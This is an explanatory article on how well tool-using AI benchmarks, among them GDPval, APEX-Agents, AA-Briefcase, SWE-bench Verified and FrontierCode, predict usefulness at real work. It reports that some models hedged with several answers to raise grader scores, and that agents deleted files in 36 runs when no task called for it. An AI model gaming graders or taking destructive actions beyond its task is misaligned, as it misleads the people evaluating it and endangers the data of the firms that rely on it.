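No one has settled who would maintain a shared standard, either. AI testing has no body like the one that issues web standards, and models change quickly enough to make any fixed harness out of date. Epoch AI gave its harness a new version number after a major upgrade in February 2026, reran key models, and removed older results from its default chart. In July, Scale doubled the step limit from 250 to 500 for newer models to give them more room to explore, according to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page. Unless Scale reruns the older models, the leaderboard will list scores obtained under different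 step limits.

### Reading a published comparison

1. Find out who ran each score. If every developer ran its own model, the table compares products.
2. Check the harness and its version for every row, including the footnotes.
3. Compare the tools, web access, and limits on turns, time and tokens.
4. Look for a result from a second harness. If the order changes, don't rely on either ranking alone.
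5. Ask how many setups the tester tried, and whether the tuning used the test's own tasks.
6. Be wary of a lead of a few points between different harnesses, even if it is larger than the stated margin of error.
7. Compare the setup with the one you would use. If they differ a lot, run a small trial of your own.

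## Do scores earned with tools say more about real work?

A test can look like a job without predicting how well a model will do that job. A firm that can't run its own trial has to rely on published scores, and it may well prefer a test with tools because the model searches messy files, builds a spreadsheet and writes a memo, as it would at work.

Testing specialists distinguish between whether a test resembles a job and whether it predicts performance in that job. Showing resemblance, or content validity, requires a list of what people in the job do, tasks drawn from across that list, and practitioners who confirm that the tasks are typical. To check prediction, or predictive validity, several models must take the test and then do real work, while people who haven't seen the scores record how much of that work they could use. The test predicts well if the models with higher scores also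 produced more usable work.

A test can predict how well a model will do real work without resembling that work. A written theory test looks nothing like driving, but it might still pick out the careful drivers. A test can also rank two models correctly and be far off on how much of the work either will get right. The ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between models, but a buyer deciding whether to hand over the work at all needs to know how much of it a model will get right.

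### Three tests built from office work

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 occupations | Banking, consulting, corporate law | Four long business projects |
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 480 at launch, 240 now | 91 |
| Files | Typically one per public task | 166 per project on average | Nearly 2,000 in total |
| Web access | Depends on who runs it | None | None |
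| What graders judge | Which finished work is better | Whether the answer meets every criterion | Criteria, analysis and presentation |
| Comparison with people | Expert's work against the model's | Experts redid 96 tasks as a check | None |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that its tasks resemble real work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within each, the five or so occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a request and a finished product. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how representative they were.

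For the main results, professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by an expert and by models, taking over an hour per comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. Two graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and a model could sometimes be recognised by its style. Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude ran in Anthropic's consumer app with its file-creation feature, while OpenAI's models had web search and a code tool.

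Patwardhan and colleagues also converted win rates into working time. Suppose an expert lets the model try first, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. Let H be the expert's time for the task, M the model's time, R the time for the review and w the model's win rate. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times as fast. But the expert also needs 109 minutes to review GPT-5's work, and must redo the task when that work isn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the average total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. Trying the model first saves time only if its win rate is above 28%, which is the model's time plus the review time, divided by the time the expert takes alone. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed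 the expert down.

That threshold depends heavily on H, which comes from experts' estimates. Patwardhan and colleagues put the median public task at 5 hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses annotations by the data company Snorkel AI, gives 2.34 hours. If the tasks took half as long and reviews still took 109 minutes, a model would have to win about 56% of comparisons to save any time. On the other hand, the formula treats all losing work as worthless, while graders found only about 29% of GPT-5's losing work unfit for use.

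The newest rankings no longer involve the experts' work, so nobody can convert their ratings into a win rate against people. On 26 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. With margins of about 26 points either way, the three are effectively tied.

GDPval scores also fall on new tasks of the same kind. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tests and training data, added 132 tasks of its own. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on the new ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 86.6% to 68.7%. The new tasks may be harder. Developers may also have trained their models on tasks like the public ones. If so, the public scores overstate how well a firm can expect the models to do on its own unpublished work.

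Mercor built its own test, *APEX-Agents*, around whole projects. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. Teams of professionals then took roles such as partner and analyst and worked on a project for five to ten days, with one person playing the client. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks they produced became the 33 "worlds" in which the agents work. Most worlds have nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets, which give the agent 63 tools.

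The worlds are elaborate, but most of the answers are short. In 422 of the original 480 tasks, the agent only has to send a message. In one of these, it must work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. A language model checks each answer against about four criteria written by experts, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. The experts who redid 96 tasks took an average of 1.37 hours per task. Their attempts were used to check the tasks and time estimates, and the leaderboard ranks only models.

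The grading originally rewarded hedging, which a client wouldn't accept. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models gave several answers to questions with only one right answer. The judge checked only whether the right answer was among them, so hedging raised the score. A banker who gives a client one valuation based on the mean and another based on the median leaves the client to choose. Version 1.1 includes an instruction to commit to one answer and gives no credit for hedged ones.

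Gemini 3 Flash led the first version in January with 24.0%. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. Some of that rise comes from clearer tasks rather than better models. The models are weaker on consistency, which matters to an employer who assigns a task only once. In September, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, yet it solved only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

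AA-Briefcase gives agents the most material to search. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing the tasks. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. Agents must produce documents such as financial models and board presentations. The rating combines pass-or-fail checks with two comparisons against another model's submission, one for the analysis and one for the presentation.

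Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on 3 December with a rating of 1811, followed by Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781. A model can rank first without being able to do the job. When the test launched in June, Claude Fable 5 came first but passed every check on only 3% of the tasks.

These tests all resemble office work, but they sometimes rank the same model differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with the leaders on GDPval-AA. On AA-Briefcase, counting each model once at its best setting, it is seventh and 139 points behind first place, with margins of error of about 10 points. The two results can't both predict how Kimi would compare with other models in the same job. GDPval-AA may be the better guide to short, self-contained requests and AA-Briefcase to long projects, but confirming that would require results from actual jobs.

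### What the sandboxes leave out

In the survey by Vidgen and colleagues, professionals spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. The rest went to tasks such as meetings, communication and administration, which these tests mostly don't cover. The tests also leave out parts of the core work, and each omission can make a task easier or harder than it would be in an office.

During a test, an agent can't ask the client questions, so it has to guess what a vague request means, which makes the request harder than it would be at work. But test writers remove most of the vagueness, which makes the task easier. GDPval's prompts give the full context. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

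APEX-Agents 1.1 hides some of that context in the emails and documents, so the agent has to look for it. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its runs and Kimi K3 in about 15%, even though the prompt mentioned that useful information might be there. An agent that doesn't look for missing information may not ask a client for it either. The test can't measure this, because none of its tasks involve a client who hasn't yet decided.

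Leaving out accounts and permissions mostly makes the test easier. In the sandbox, the agent can open every file from the start, whereas a new employee may wait days for access to the payroll system and may never get access to some folders. GDPval excludes tasks that need proprietary software or personal data. A model's score therefore doesn't show whether it would stay within its permissions, or notice when it can open a file it shouldn't read.

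Mistakes have no consequences in a sandbox, which also makes the test easier. None of the original APEX-Agents tasks called for deleting a file, but agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs. GPT-5.2 did so in 21 runs, or about one in every 180 of its runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in five. The two models had nearly the same score, but the difference in deletions would matter to a firm that gave them access to its only copy of a contract. GDPval's win rate counts all losses equally, but experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

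The agent starts each AA-Briefcase task with no memory of earlier weeks, so its earlier mistakes don't carry over. But it also has to search through hundreds of files each time, while an employee in week five would remember where the figures are. This probably lowers its score. Artificial Analysis found that the best models passed about 55% of checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

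The agent also works without a colleague's comments, which makes the test harder than a job in which somebody reviews a draft and sends it back. The size of this effect is easiest to study in programming, where review is routine.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A bug fix passes SWE-bench Verified if the project's automated tests succeed. In an open-source project, a maintainer then decides whether to merge the fix into the main code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

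METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' fixes that passed the tests. Some fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

Maintainers are also inconsistent. They approved only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had already merged, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

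Because both numbers come from the same fixes, the gap between them reflects the standard for accepting a fix. The results also suggest that models can rank differently under the two standards. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may well do better. METR also stresses that human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the agents had no chance to do so.

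Noise in maintainers' decisions limits how well any test can predict them. Suppose two maintainers judge the same fixes independently and their verdicts correlate at 0.5. Even a perfect measure of quality could then correlate with one maintainer's verdicts at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging over many fixes per model reduces this problem for comparisons between models.

FrontierCode tries to score fixes by the maintainer's standard. The software company Cognition worked with more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For every task, a maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, which would each stop the merge if failed. A fix that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets, including less serious ones such as readability.

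Several of the checks test more than whether the program works. One limits which files the agent may change and by how much. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code doesn't detect the problem. The task's author also looks for loopholes by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution.

In one task, the agent has to create a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, so an ordinary test of the output would have passed this code. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

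The next table shows the late-November scores Mercor lists for four models on both benchmarks. Each score comes from the model's best reasoning setting.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | FrontierCode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2 | 54.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.7 | 52.1 |

The gap of 40 points or more overstates the effect of the stricter standard, because FrontierCode also has different and harder tasks. METR's comparison is smaller and older but better suited to measuring that effect.

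Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts bad fixes 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, and they call its ranking the most accurate available. The 81% figure measures how well the grading matches the maintainers' standard. Supporting the claim about the ranking would require evidence that models with higher FrontierCode scores also get more of their fixes merged in real projects. That seems plausible, since maintainers wrote the criteria, but Lu and colleagues present no such results.

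METR mentions one result from actual work, its early 2025 finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. A single result can't show how closely scores track usefulness, but it shows that models can score respectably without benefiting the people who use them.

### Six days on an open research question

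Maintainers can at least run a fix and see what it does, but researchers also have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's own authors review the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it.

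The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, a computer with full web access, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their decisions.

Based on the logs, the agents' problems were mostly poor judgement. They proposed ideas similar to the original authors', then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

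Unlike the agents in METR's study, these agents got feedback. AI reviewers commented on dozens of drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the authors made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. This suggests that, at least in research, a round of review may not be enough to close the gap between test scores and acceptable work. Feedback from a human colleague might have worked better.

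Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and it failed in much the same ways. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the result is weaker evidence of what agents can do in December 2026.

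It is still a useful warning about tests with tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 95% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published studies. That score may have been a good guide to the engineering, which Opus 4.8 handled easily. But it did not measure how well an agent could choose the key experiment for a question or recognise a dead end, because in a reproduction someone else has already done both.

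### Would a tool-free score predict any worse?

None of these studies compares how well scores earned with and without tools predict performance on real work. METR and Kirgis and colleagues tested only agents with tools. Their results show that success with tools can overstate how useful a model is, but they don't show whether a tool-free score would have been more misleading.

Suitable pairs of tests exist. Besides APEX-Agents, Mercor runs APEX-1, which covers the same three professions and primary-care medicine. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes it as 400 tasks that the model answers in a single turn, with no chance to act and then look again. In November, Gemini 4 Argon led APEX-1 with 81.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon had 80.0%. Carbon led APEX-Agents by a similarly small margin. A bank could choose a model from either list, but it would need records of the models' work at the bank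 to know which list had led to the better choice.

A direct study would score a dozen models on both tests, assign real tasks to them at random, and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Without random assignment, staff would give the hardest tasks to the model they trust most, which could make the best model look mediocre.

Even then, a dozen models might be too few. Suppose the tool-equipped scores correlated at 0.8 with the usable share of the work, and the tool-free scores at 0.6. With 12 models, the usual 95% confidence interval would be 0.42 to 0.94 for the tool-equipped scores and 0.04 to 0.87 for the tool-free scores. Comparing the two correlations directly could be somewhat more precise, because both tests use the same models, but it might still not show which test predicts better. The study would also have to include weaker models, because the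 four in the table above have FrontierCode scores within 2.5 points of each other, which is too little variation to predict much from.
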